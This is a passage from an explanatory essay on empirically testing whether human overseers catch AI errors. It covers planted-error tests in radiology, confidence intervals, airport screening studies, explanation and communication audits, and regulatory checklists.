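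The test set also needs to include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. No system found seven of the errors, and Litvak had created all seven by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may miss different things, but a test made up only of false statements would not show whether a radiologist notices that a report omits a nodule.

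An overseer's hit rate on planted errors depends on how hard the errors are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was wrong by two points and 55% when it was wrong by four. An organisation could make its overseers look better by planting more obvious errors, so it should report how hard the errors were to spot along with the hit rate.

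The next step is to hide the test cases among the radiologist's usual scans. The safest method is to use old scans whose correct reading the hospital has since established, with the patients' identities changed. Each needs a full patient file and any earlier scans, because a missing file would reveal the test and keep the radiologist from finding the smoking history. Some of the old scans should come with correct drafts, or she could learn to reject anything that looks like a test. On average, two of the 18 scans in a session might be test cases, one with a wrong draft and one with a correct draft, at random positions.

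The hospital then scores her answers. It should count a hit only if she finds the planted mistake, since some physicians in the experiment with patient messages edited faulty drafts but left the error in. Her false-alarm rate is the share of correct test drafts that she flags. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate this rate because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct outputs, which is a sensitivity of about 1.1 in signal detection theory.

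Finally, the hospital has to remove each planted error before it can harm anyone. At the airport, the system immediately shows the screener whether she has found a fake threat, and she then examines the same bag again without it. In the hospital, the software should reveal the test as soon as the overseer signs the report, whether or not she found the mistake. Test records should have no connection to the systems that book scans and send letters, and the session shouldn't close until the software has accounted for every test report. If the overseer escalates a test case, the duty consultant must be able to recognise it before he calls a ward.

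### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a radiologist catches 18 of 20 planted errors, a hit rate of 90%. Her true rate could be quite different, because another 20 errors might have given another result. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One common version, the Wilson interval, is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

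Here *p* is the observed hit rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96.

| Errors caught | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

With 20 errors, the hospital can't tell whether she misses one in thirty or nearly one in three. If five of the 20 were omissions and she caught three, the hospital knows almost nothing about how well she finds omissions.

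At one planted error per session and one session per working day, she would need most of a year to reach 200. Ten radiologists could reach 200 between them in 20 sessions each, which is enough for a fairly precise figure for the group but not for ranking its members.

Buser and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the airport study by measuring reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them instead of chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching that level took 214 fake threats per screener on average, and in the last six months of the study, about four in five screeners saw too few to reach it.

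Planted errors also can't show how many real errors get through. To estimate that, someone has to re-examine a random sample of approved outputs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record what kind of human review each sampled output had, which defects turned up later, how serious they were and how long they took to find. In the example of the two overseers, a random 100 of Overseer B's approved outputs would contain nearly five errors on average. More than half of such samples from Overseer A would contain none, so finding no errors in one sample doesn't prove that she misses none.

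### Testing explanations and communication

To test its explanations, an organisation has to compare the reasons it gave with the record of what drove each decision. The bank could take 50 recent refusals and have a tester work out the main cause of each from the officer's notes, the score and a rerun of the system with changed data. The tester shouldn't see what the bank told the applicants until she has finished. She would then sort the cases into those where the reasons match, those where they conflict, and those where the record doesn't contain enough to tell. The woman who was told that her income was too low would be in the second group if the bank had rerun her score, and in the third if it had kept only the officer's click.

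The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit guidance, tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it, as well as the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions. The loan officer agreed with the system, so a log of overrides alone would not include that decision.

The bank could also give officers pairs of invented applications that differ only in length of credit history. If an officer approves one, refuses the other and writes "income too low", the stated reason is wrong or at least incomplete.

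Software logs are more useful for disproving an explanation than for confirming one. Suppose a radiologist writes that a patient needs no further scan because he has never smoked, but the log shows that nobody opened his file. Her account of the decision is then doubtful, even if he has never smoked. If the log shows that she opened the file, she may still not have read the entry on smoking.

Testing communication means testing the recipients. The hospital could ring a random sample of patients a few days after their letters arrive and ask what the scan showed, what happens next, and what they will do if no appointment comes. The caller should let each patient answer in her own words rather than ask whether she understood the letter, because a patient who has misunderstood it can honestly say yes. The caller should then compare the answers with the doctor's notes and correct any mistake before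 hanging up.

The hospital should also break these results down by question. If 36 of 40 patients know that they need another scan but only 22 know whom to call when no date arrives, the hospital knows which sentence of the letter to rewrite. It should record whom it couldn't reach, since people who don't answer the phone may also be more likely to miss a scan. A year later, it can check how many patients came for their scan. A missed appointment alone wouldn't show that the letter was unclear, because the patient may have understood it but had no way to travel.

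### Checklists and empirical tests

Regulators will have to decide how much of this testing to demand. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe options for Article 14 of the AI Act, ranging from checklists to empirical tests.

A checklist turns the law into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has had training, whether somebody has told her about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. A company can satisfy every item with an overseer who catches none of the AI's errors. A longer list doesn't solve this problem, because there is no limit to how many items it could include or how specific each could be.

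In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers measure whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This gives direct evidence of effectiveness, but it requires people who can run such studies. A result from one hospital may not apply to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

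Johann Laux warned that instructing an overseer doesn't show that the instructions work. He said in the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast that researchers would ideally evaluate every oversight policy before anyone really trusted it, but he accepted that businesses may be unable to wait.

Both methods are hard to apply when people disagree about what counts as an error. Laux gave the example of a hiring system whose developer requires the less-favoured group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. From ten men and ten women, the system picks four men and three women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer may reasonably think this result is fair. A test with planted errors would have to count her approval as either a miss or a correct judgement.

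Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That condition seems too weak, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It would make more sense to require tests wherever a missed error could do serious harm, and to use checklists for things an auditor can see, such as whether the stop button exists.

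EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, which EDPS did not design as a formal compliance test. It includes a question on whether the institution regularly plants anomalies and measures how accurately and quickly operators respond. The checklist sets no minimum score, so an institution whose operators caught only 10% of the anomalies could still answer yes.

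### Cost, distrust and behaviour under test

Testing takes experts away from other work. If ten radiologists each read 20 wrong and 20 right test drafts at 12 minutes per draft, the hospital loses 80 hours of their time, plus the time needed to prepare the cases. Hospitals that use the same drafting tool could share cases, and a department could test most heavily after the tool is updated. For outputs that do little harm when wrong, testing may well take more time than it is worth. But where an error could delay a cancer diagnosis, a hospital that can't spare the time to test its overseers has little basis for relying on them as a safeguard.

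Staff may also see planted errors as a trap. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm, and gives an example from Poland's public employment services. A handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made, and a trainer warned them not to correct its profiles of jobseekers "because the Ministry will check it". Staff rarely corrected the profiles. Monitoring could therefore suppress the oversight it is meant to improve, especially if staff think that only their overrides attract attention.

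The hospital can reduce this risk by telling radiologists in advance that some test drafts contain planted errors and others are correct. It can publish only group results, and ask after each miss whether the file was available and the radiologist had enough time. It can't honestly promise that scores will never affect anyone, because a doctor who keeps missing dangerous errors has to stop checking drafts until she improves. But the hospital should require stronger evidence for that decision than 20 test cases.

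The hardest objection to answer is that people behave differently under test. People are more likely to miss rare errors, and planting errors makes them less rare. If 5% of real drafts are wrong, a radiologist who reads 16 real drafts in a session will see 0.8 wrong drafts on average, and one planted error raises that to 1.8. She may catch more errors as a result than she would without the tests. Airports want this effect, and a hospital that plants errors permanently gets the benefit every day, but if it tests for only one month a year, the score describes only that month.

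Overseers may also learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of the fake threat images looked unrealistic. In their own data, hit rates rose over four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had got used to the images. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

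They also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more fake threats were also more likely to find the real items, which suggests that the scores measure something useful. But hit rates were lower in the covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of the fakes will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats. A hospital can make a similar comparison by having an outside radiologist re-read a random sample of signed scans, since the first radiologist couldn't have known that those scans would be used as a test.
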